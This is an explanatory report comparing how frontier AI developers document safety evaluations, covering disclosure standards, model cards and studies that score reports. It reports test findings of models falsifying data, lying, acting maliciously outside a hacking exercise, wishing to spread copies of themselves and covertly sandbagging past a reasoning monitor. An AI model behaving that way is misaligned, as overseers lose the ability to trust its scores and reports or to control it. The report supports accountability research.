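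In *AI Model Facts*, Perault makes the opposing proposal for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups and so has an interest in keeping their legal duties light. He would require developers of base models to publish a brief sheet listing the training data's cutoff date, the release date, supported languages, the company's headquarters and links to its terms. The sheet might also include scores on well-established benchmarks. Developers could publish more, but the law would not require them to disclose how they tested for danger.

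### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes: "The model does not provide significant uplift to people seeking biological weapons." Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with the model compared with what they can do without it. The sentence doesn't explain which people, what other help they have or how much uplift would be significant. A version that followed STREAM might read like this, with invented numbers:

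> We were concerned that the model could help people with at most an undergraduate science degree to produce a known virus. They would need to fix failed laboratory procedures, so we asked the model 400 multiple-choice questions about how to do that. Two virologists wrote the questions and two others checked them. The appendix shows one of average difficulty. We tested a version of the released model without its safeguards, gave it web search and took its most common answer from five attempts at each question. Over ten runs it averaged 41 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36 to 46). Thirty biology undergraduates averaged 52 per cent (47 to 57). Each had two hours for 50 random questions, with web search but no AI, and could earn a bonus. Before testing, we told a government AI institute that a score below the students' would be strong evidence that the model lacked this ability, and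 that a higher score would lead to more tests. We conclude that the model probably can't give such people useful laboratory advice today. Better tools could add 8 points to its score within six months, which would put it close to the students. Our safety team had nine days to consider the results. One of its six members thought the questions covered too few techniques, so an outside virologist reviewed the questions before we released the model.

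The new claim is narrower and applies for a shorter time. It also no longer mentions uplift, because a benchmark doesn't measure it. To measure uplift, the developer would have to compare people who use the model with people who don't, and STREAM so far has only preliminary guidance on such studies.

A report should also use the word "significant" carefully. Suppose 12 of 60 people complete a task without the model and 15 of 60 complete it with the model. The success rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent, and the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10 points worse to 20 points better, so the model might have doubled the success rate. Reporting "no significant uplift" would be statistically correct but would badly mislead readers who take "significant" to mean "large".

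An audit card would add the terms of the testing. For example, it might record that the developer chose a testing firm without inviting other bids, paid it $150,000 whatever the result, and gave it three weeks with the model but no chance to fine-tune it. It might also record that the contract let the developer remove dangerous details but not change the conclusions. The card would include a warning that the result no longer applies if the developer trains the model further.

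The short card from *EvalCards* would reduce the claim to one line giving the task (laboratory troubleshooting), the metric (accuracy) and the scores (33 per cent with a plain prompt and 41 per cent with the fuller method). The software from Ghosh and colleagues would take the published score and flag that only the developer had reported it and that some settings were missing. Perault's fact sheet would probably omit the claim, since the developer's own weapons test is not a standard benchmark.

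### How much work, and how much reasoning?

| Proposal | Scope | Work for the developer | Reasoning or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Up to 28 items, with a three-page template | Both |
| Audit Cards | Any formal evaluation | Six parts, with reasons for the main choices | Both |
| EvalCards | Capability and safety benchmarks | One short card per model | Data, with optional notes |
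| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | Little, since software collects most of it | Mostly data |
| AI Model Facts | Base models | A brief fact sheet | Data only |

The work STREAM requires depends on how many tests a developer runs. A report on ten multiple-choice benchmarks with human baselines would have to meet 155 items, although one description of the threat or the prompts can cover several tests. McCaslin and colleagues found that many items take only a few sentences. Human baselines take much more work, but a developer without one can explain why and offer another comparison.

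Perault argues that startups don't have the lawyers and compliance staff to produce long disclosures, especially if they face penalties for mistakes. This is a reasonable argument against imposing the same duty on every developer, but a weaker one against requirements for the largest. California's law already requires less of smaller developers. *EvalCards* adds that a team able to train a model with billions of parameters can probably afford to run a standard set of tests.

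Perault also makes a constitutional argument. US courts readily allow the government to compel commercial disclosures only when they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. He cites two federal appeals court decisions against California laws, one on assessments of risks to children and one on reports about content moderation. He thinks making AI developers speculate about future harm would likewise force them to express opinions. If he is right, the forecasts and accounts of disagreement would be the hardest parts of STREAM to require under US law. The argument doesn't apply to plain facts such as the number of questions, the model version and the margin of error, or to what companies publish voluntarily.

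A short sheet would suit some readers. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said policymakers have little time and tend to read evaluation reports at a high level. But Perault's sheet leaves out the findings people read safety reports for, so it would work better as a cover page than as a replacement.

### Do checklists reward form over evidence?

Any checklist can turn into box-ticking. *EvalCards* uses the term "compliance washing" for cases where a developer satisfies a rule with an incomplete or methodologically weak disclosure. Ghosh and colleagues add that earlier forms and checklists took a lot of effort and few developers adopted them.

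STREAM is open to this objection because it covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A company could fully document a test so hard or so irrelevant that any model would fail it, then present the low score as reassuring. Its report would rate higher under STREAM than a poor description of an excellent study.

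They counter that full reporting lets experts see the flaw. A biologist can object that a sample question has nothing to do with making a weapon only if the developer discloses the question. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it assumes that someone with the right expertise reads the report and that the disclosures are true. Staufer and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify them.

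Of all the items in these standards, an independently confirmed threshold is probably the best protection against a well-presented but empty report. A company can write a plausible justification for its method after seeing the results, but it can't quietly change a threshold it has already given to an outside body, as long as that body is willing to say publicly what the threshold was.

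## How do the reports of the leading closed-model developers differ?

OpenAI and xAI each reported a similar score for a 2026 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, but they described the results differently. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 per cent and Grok 4.20 scored 54 per cent, while human virologists average 22 per cent. OpenAI compared Astra's score with 31 per cent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile gets. Based on this test and three others, it rated Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, a level that requires extra safeguards. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 matched or beat the human baseline on questions of this kind and that the company had added filters for restricted knowledge, but it did not assign the model a level.

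### Five reports side by side

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It finds them strongest where an outsider can follow the reasoning from a test to a threshold, then to the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision to release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) follows that order closely.

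The table covers one flagship model from each company, or two versions in Meta's case, and not all of them are the newest. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index that presents safety reports as trading cards, also lists Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, and Google DeepMind has a card for Gemini 4 Argon. The table is therefore a better guide to how the companies report than to how dangerous their current models are.

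| | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Google: Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Meta: Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) | xAI: Grok 4.20 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 244 pages | About 28,000 words | Short card plus a separate report | One long report per version | 8 pages |
| Main risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber, misalignment | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement, misalignment | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, AI research, manipulation | Chemistry and biology, loss of control, among others | Biology and chemistry, cyber, manipulation, loss of control |
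| Threshold finding | Unsure about known chemical and biological weapons | "Critical" for cyber, "High" for biology and chemistry, below "High" for self-improvement | No Critical Capability Level reached | "High risk" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after | No level named |
| Main reason given | Trends and staff impressions, because many tests had become too easy | Test scores, expert-led trials and outside tests | Set out in the separate report | Safeguards reduce the risk | Results close to those of other frontier models |
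| Deception or sabotage | Risk very low, but higher than for earlier models | Many tests, including evasion of monitoring | Exploratory tests | Loss of control "moderate or lower" | Tests of lying and an audit for sabotage |
| Unfavourable result admitted | Late oversights risked underestimating the model | Harder to monitor than its predecessor | Known limitations listed in the card | High risk without safeguards | Carried out 30 per cent of openly malicious agent tasks |

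The reports differ even more in how much they disclose about the tests themselves. OpenAI's and xAI's are the clearest contrast:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Several, including one that doesn't refuse dangerous requests | The final version for most tests; outsiders had an early one |
| Elicitation | Tools, effort and number of attempts given for many tests; scores treated as a lower bound | Few details of tools, prompts or attempts |
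| Baselines | Human experts for biology; mostly GPT-5.6 Sol elsewhere | Human scores for biology and chemistry, none for cyber |
| Safeguard tests | The model alone, the filters, and both together | Mostly the model; one sentence on how well the input filter works |
| Outside testers | Most named, with results and some of the conditions | Unnamed, with no results |

### The same words can describe different things

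The threshold findings are hard to compare because companies apply their labels at different points. Meta, for example, rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" under its framework before safeguards. With safeguards in place, Meta judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower" in every area and released the model.

OpenAI's labels describe what a model can do, so Astra stays "Critical" however good its protections are. Google's thresholds also apply to the model "without additional mitigations" (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Meta's "moderate" describes a product with its protections in place, so it is not directly comparable to OpenAI's "Critical".

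Meta's method has an advantage because customers use the product with its safeguards, but the conclusion then depends on those safeguards. As Samadi points out, readers need to know how Meta tested them, how well they hold up against determined attackers and what Meta will monitor after release.

Scoring choices can also decide a finding. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about the practical knowledge that someone making a weapon would need. Astra scored 63 per cent, below the threshold of 80. But it had declined to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer the score rose to 90. This is deliberately pessimistic, because the model might have got some of those questions wrong. OpenAI published both numbers, so a reader who dislikes the adjustment can ignore it. (Astra would still be over the threshold on two of the four tests.)

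### How OpenAI decided that Astra was "Critical"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

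OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. By the release on September 3, OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding.

Some of the evidence came from benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets the source code and the fix for each flaw, and earns more credit the closer it comes to running its own code on the target. Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

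OpenAI warned that this score might be too high because Astra's training data probably included information about some old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

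These tests start from known flaws, while the threshold is about finding new ones in well-defended products. OpenAI's own experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra received a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of the task). The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but could not offer ideas.

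Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the build lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours in total.

The outside evidence was more mixed. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and found a flaw that would let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

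OpenAI doesn't explain how Irregular's result fits with its own result on the browser. Irregular worked without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave the model web access and more than a day, which might account for the difference. The two groups may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI withheld the names of its targets because some systems may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't settle the question.

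OpenAI describes the rating, in terms close to the first condition, as an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. But one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many", even with Irregular's results added. The rating is therefore a judgement, and probably a cautious one, since it commits OpenAI to stronger safeguards. Readers can use the evidence to challenge it because OpenAI published the definition, the successes and the result that counts against the rating.

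### How xAI and Google support their cyber findings

xAI based its conclusion about Grok 4.20 on a single benchmark, CyBench, a set of hacking exercises. Grok 4.20 solved 53 per cent of them without guidance, up from 43 per cent for Grok 4. xAI wrote that the model "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" and that it therefore did not believe Grok 4.20 substantially increased the risk.

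xAI's card leaves out the scores of the other frontier models it compares its model with, so readers can't check the comparison. Matching those models is also reassuring only if they are safe. xAI dated the card April 7, 2026, the same day Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. xAI's model was surely weaker than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's report made it much less reassuring for a model to be no worse than the others.

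xAI offers Grok 4.20 in single-agent and multi-agent modes, but it measured hacking ability only in single-agent mode. Several agents might do no better than one on CyBench, but OpenAI thought it worth testing Astra with 64. xAI also reports in its model card that Grok 4.20 scored 91 per cent on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, up from 79 for Grok 4, but it doesn't discuss this result when it draws its conclusion.

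xAI may well be right about the model, as nothing in the card suggests that Grok 4.20 could break into a modern browser unaided. What readers can't find is the score that would have changed xAI's mind.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* instead examines how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. This approach covers attackers who already have the skills and would only work faster with the model's help, whom a test of whether the model can break in alone might miss. It also requires more assumptions, because someone has to estimate what an attack costs without the model.

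### Who else tested the models, and what they found

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one level of effort and 51 per cent at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

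The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it still did this in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the setting was fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its behaviour.

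OpenAI summarizes these findings in its own card. It gives the testers' time and access in several cases, but not the terms governing what they could publish. This was also the weakest area in the earlier reports that researchers have surveyed. xAI discloses far less and does not name its outside testers or report their findings.

xAI does report unflattering results of its own. Grok 4.20 lied in 27 per cent of cases on a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, though this was an improvement on 43 per cent for Grok 4. When xAI asked what it would do without any duties or limits, the model expressed a wish to modify itself, spread copies of itself and explore the universe. It is hard to know what to make of the second result, but many companies would have left it out.

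The most worrying result in the Astra card comes from OpenAI's own tests of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the answers Astra had spoiled, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

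This matters for every other low score in the report, because a low score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI instructed Astra to cheat in this test, and it has no evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed on the real tests.

Most readers will see only the summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven points about the launch, including the Critical rating and the loss of monitorability, both of which a company might prefer to play down. Its point on alignment says that Astra is better aligned than Sol but doesn't mention the British institute's simulated attacks.

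### What outsiders could not reproduce in Anthropic's card

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, made a similar complaint about Anthropic. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June 2026 card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models.

Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some rely on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods. Others need a very large amount of computing power or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public API. When Simula published its summary, outsiders couldn't have rerun even the ordinary tests, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export-control directive.

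A result that nobody can reproduce may still be correct, and a company has good reasons to test a model with better tools than its customers have, since a weak test could miss a dangerous ability. But the company could also publish a second score, obtained with the public version and ordinary tools, that outsiders could check.

Simula's sharper criticism is that Anthropic reported unfavorable results with little emphasis, beneath a reassuring headline. In tests by the British institute that Anthropic included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, and the model handled the risk of self-harm less well. Simula called the way these results were reported the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

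The criticism seems fair, although the significance of a sevenfold increase depends on whether the rate started at 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. Anthropic did at least publish the figures that Simula used to criticise it.

Simula also objected that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which is when test questions end up in the training data. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling the user. This affects the card's usefulness as well as the user's work, because someone who repeats a test may get a lower score and have no way of knowing why.

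Simula found regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 similar to those in Anthropic's, and it rated Anthropic as more open than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about comparisons with competitors. It doesn't single out Anthropic as the worst of the three.

### Google's two documents

Google divides its reporting on a model between a short model card and longer documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as a source of "essential information" and technical reports as similar to academic papers. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google added a separate frontier safety report.

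According to the Gemini 3 Pro card, the model reached none of Google's Critical Capability Levels. Readers need the safety report to find out what those levels are and how Google tested for them. Samadi notes that Google also has a methodology supplement, where it discloses that some scores for rival models came from their developers rather than from its own tests.

This division makes sense because a customer who wants to know what a model is for can read a few pages, while a biosecurity expert can go straight to the evidence. Samadi thinks a set of documents may even be clearer than one long report, provided that readers can reliably find their way through it. The division becomes a problem when people share the card by itself and treat its one-line finding as the full argument.

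Readers have to go through more documents for newer models. Google DeepMind refers readers of its Gemini 3.1 Pro card to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's known limitations, acceptable uses and evaluation approach. They then have to consult the November 2025 safety report, which Google wrote under version 3.0 of its framework. Google DeepMind replaced that version with 3.1 in April 2026, so anyone checking a model released since then must also work out whether the definitions have changed.

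Referring back to an earlier model's report avoids repetition if the two models have the same limitations. It is riskier when the newer model is more capable or has a special purpose. Fortune reported Kevin Bankston's 2025 warning that Google's policy of one fuller report per model family might leave out versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. Those versions can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

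### Why page counts are a poor measure

Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is a good example of what a long report contains. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 122 pages, of which 36 cover frontier risks, 29 assess the models' alignment, about ten cover more ordinary safety tests, and only two cover the work of outside testers. The total excludes a separate 25-page report on safeguards. Samadi gives 124 pages for the same card, perhaps because he read a later revision.

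Page counts give all of this material equal weight. If Anthropic had doubled the alignment section and cut the outside tests, the card would have been longer but, for many readers, less useful. Page counts also put Google at a disadvantage because it splits up its material, and favour companies that cover several models in one file. Samadi warns that a very comprehensive report, such as Meta's first one for Muse Spark, can make readers confident before they have understood its limits.

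Length still matters up to a point. The Grok 4.20 card has eight pages, including more than a page of references, and xAI could not have explained a dozen tests properly in the rest. But xAI could have fixed some of the worst omissions in half a page by adding rival models' CyBench scores, the score that would have worried xAI, and the names of its outside testers. Those additions would have helped more than another fifty pages of benchmark tables.

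OpenAI published the Astra card as a web page, so it has no fixed page count. Free Systems puts its length at about 28,000 words, but OpenAI keeps adding to it. On September 22 OpenAI added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another on a set of always-on agents called dots. Customers first got access to Astra before either appendix was published. On September 9 OpenAI made a much smaller change that probably mattered more to them. It added a warning that a test in which Astra never misbehaved does not show that the model will behave reliably elsewhere.

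## What have studies that score safety reports found?

Several groups of researchers have scored developers' reports and disclosures against fixed criteria, and one company's results can vary widely. xAI got about 80 per cent in one study, 14 out of 100 in another and an F in a third. The researchers measured different things, and that difference matters more than the numbers when interpreting the scores.

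### Has openness fallen since 2024?

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies since 2023 on 100 indicators of what they disclose, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. The same study was later published in a journal (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026).

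The three averages are not directly comparable. In 2023 the team looked up what ten companies had already published. In 2024 it asked companies to submit their own reports, and the fourteen that did disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Much of the rise from 37 to 58 therefore came from the change of method. This was still a real gain, since the new information became public, but the companies disclosed it because Stanford asked, not in the documents they publish at launch.

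In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy, and scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time. The newcomers scored poorly, with DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent fall. Even that comparison is imperfect, because five of the companies from 2024 had dropped out.

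According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent. The Stanford team itself compiled the information on six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, with some help from an AI agent. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a refusal to take part.

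Even so, some of the decline is probably real. OpenAI's score fell 14 points and Meta's fell 29, although both companies submitted reports in both years. IBM and Writer, by contrast, improved on the harder indicators. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a decline under any criteria.

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the project's history. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

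Only ten of the 100 indicators concern a model's risks and the protections built into it. Others cover the sources of training data, water use, the developer's organisation chart and its largest government contracts. IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't mean that it tests its models for danger better than Anthropic does. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish some risk evaluations but often leave out the details an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

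### How well do reports document a single test?

Reed and colleagues studied only the chemical and biological benchmarks in three reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared each report's description of each test with the STREAM standard, in which McCaslin and colleagues list the details that experts need to judge a result.

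These reports were among the most detailed available at the time, so the results probably overstate the quality of the industry's reporting. Reed and colleagues also used the June 27 revision of Google's card, not the much thinner April version.

| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
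| Confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of prompts, tools and attempts | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Reed and colleagues then counted each item by its best treatment in any of the three reports. Together, the companies at least partly met 16 of 23 items, including eight in full. Companies could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. Google could add human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic could add confidence intervals. This would take little work, since some of the missing facts are already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

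None of the reports met the other seven items. The most important of these is probably stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally before testing, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but neither report explained which combination of results would have meant a higher risk level. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether any realistic result would have stopped the release.

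The comparison covers three reports and one area of risk, and the companies wrote all three before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra supports this, since it lists the threshold for a biology test next to the score.

### Counting topics with language models

Reading reports this closely is slow. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the work and scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. They listed the topics that a model's documentation should cover and gave them weights that add up to 100. (They report 23 topics, but their table has 36.) Their software searched the web for public documents on each topic. Three language models then labelled the results "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" by majority vote.

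xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most developers were below 60. The biggest loss of points came from deception, meaning tests of whether a model misleads people. That topic is worth four points per model, or 200 across all 50, and the models lost 148 of them. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (invented facts) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

The software is cheap enough to run on every release, whereas assembling a panel of experts each time would be impractical. However, Mamirov and colleagues report no check against human scorers, so the error rate is unknown. If the search misses a document, the software may record a topic as absent when the developer has covered it.

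The weights are also debatable. Safety tests and critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, sensibly make up 45 of the 100 points, but a description of the training data earns up to 7 points and the results of red teaming only 1. The list doesn't include danger thresholds, outside testers or automated AI research, so a company loses no points for leaving them out.

Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies might write their reports to score well, but argue that this is hard because the language models check for specific information rather than a heading. That should catch an empty section, but is much less likely to catch a detailed account of a test that was too easy to reveal anything.

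### Grading the testing itself

The company grades that Axios reported in July come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, and only part of it concerns safety reports. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

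The most relevant area is risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how much effort developers put into eliciting those capabilities, and outside testing and review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) all failed. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests of automated research and misalignment.

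The reviewers also criticised the leading companies. Almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A model can cause harm while it is used inside the company, so a report published in time for customers may be too late for that risk.

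They also complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. Companies do sometimes take part in these trials, but they don't repeat them for every model. According to the same grading sheets, Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, though not for Opus 4.7, the model under review, and Panoplia Laboratories included Gemini 2.5 Pro in a randomised trial of laboratory work by novices.

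The institute also grades "information sharing", where Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B- and xAI a D. This grade is a poor guide to the quality of safety reports, because its ten indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts, has signed the EU Code of Practice, supports safety laws, answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence.

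### Why xAI gets both 80 per cent and an F

The disagreement doesn't come from different documents, or not mainly. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed xAI's November 2025 card for Grok 4.1, and the Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of the same card. (The 80 per cent is an average for the company, so it may include other Grok models.)

The card reports tests on biology and chemistry, hacking, deception and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. All of these are on the list that Mamirov and colleagues used, where they are worth 16 points in total. The institute's grading sheet records the same tests, but also notes that xAI had assigned the model no risk level and reported nothing on automated AI research. On elicitation, the sheet lists only that xAI had tested versions without safeguards. One reviewer wrote of "gaping holes". The reviewers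 gave heavy weight to the missing tests of automated AI research, but xAI lost no points for them in the *Atlas*, which does not score such tests.

The F is also a grade for the company rather than its model card. It includes failing grades for governance, plans to control much more powerful AI, and current harms. On current harms, reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images, including of minors. No model card could have made up for these failing grades. In risk assessment alone, xAI got a D-, which is still bad but much less of a contradiction, and ranked fifth of nine.

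The score of 14 out of 100 is for an older model, Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Wan et al., 2025). It is low mostly because xAI doesn't disclose how it builds models or how people use them. The assessment also used stricter criteria than the *Atlas*. For training data, it required the five largest sources of each kind, while the *Atlas* only required a description that its language models judged specific enough to call "detailed".

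| | What a high score suggests | What it leaves open | xAI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | Public documents cover the expected topics in some detail | Whether the tests were any good | About 80 per cent |
| STREAM comparison | Experts have enough detail to criticise a test | Whether the test was any good, and how the report covers other risks | Not scored |
| Transparency Index | The company is open about its data, computing, users and policies | How well it tests for danger | 14 out of 100 |
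| AI Safety Index | Reviewers approve of the company's safety practices | What the company does but doesn't disclose | F overall, D- for risk assessment |

The STREAM comparison is the most useful of these for judging a safety report's quality, but it covers the fewest reports. The *Atlas* covers the most, and its criteria are the easiest to meet without good evidence. I would give its 80 per cent score for xAI little weight as a sign of safety, though it is reasonable evidence that the company had written something about most of the expected topics.

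None of the four studies helps much in judging whether reports were late. Two of the Transparency Index's 100 points require a developer to publish its evaluations of capabilities and risks when it releases the model. Reed and colleagues gave Google credit for a model card revised 94 days after the public first got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### An invented report

Suppose a company publishes a report with nine short paragraphs, each giving the name of a test and a score. On a checklist of ten equally weighted topics, the report would get 90 per cent if those paragraphs covered every topic except child safety.

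The paragraph on biology reads: "The model answered 31 per cent of 200 multiple-choice questions about virology correctly, so we consider the biological risk low." About 19 of STREAM's items apply to a test like this. The paragraph might get some credit for four of them (the number of questions, their format, the average score and the conclusion), or 21 per cent before an assessor takes off points for incomplete answers. Readers don't know who wrote the questions, whether the model had its safeguards on or how a virologist would have scored.

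The report doesn't mention training data, so it would get no points for openness about data. A panel grading the company's safety practice would have the hardest job, because it couldn't tell whether the company had spent three months working with outside biologists and left that out, or had run the test in one afternoon. The report would contain the same paragraph in either case, and the panel would probably give the same low grade.

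If the real result was 61 per cent and somebody typed 31, the model would be far better at virology than the report claims. The report's conclusion might then be wrong, but its scores would all stay the same.

Studies that score safety reports can't show whether the reported results are true. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Outsiders could catch some errors by repeating the tests, and the Transparency Index gives developers credit for publishing the code and prompts needed to do so. But developers may have good reasons not to publish the code and prompts for tests involving weapons.

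## What do developers withhold from public reports, and when is that justified?

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its system for monitoring AI agents misses some of their activity and can be disabled in simple ways. It described the specific weaknesses only in an unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A security-focused blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), called this reasonable but "a notable extra gap in transparency". Both judgements seem right. Readers know the weaknesses exist but have to trust Anthropic about how serious they are.

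### The reasons developers give

The best-known reason for withholding information is that it could help someone cause harm. For this reason, OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that GPT-6 Astra broke into, so readers can't judge how well defended those targets were. This justification should weaken over time, because OpenAI could name the targets at little risk once the flaws are fixed and most users have updated.

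Developers also keep test questions private because published questions tend to end up in training data and inflate later scores. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's evaluations did leak into training data. But this risk doesn't justify hiding every question. Anthropic did so with its private bioweapons test for Claude Opus 4, which left readers unsure what the score measured. Reed and colleagues argue that a developer can publish one example and still keep many of the benefits of a private test. For Anthropic's test, that would have meant publishing one of 33 questions. OpenAI has already published a partly redacted example in another report.

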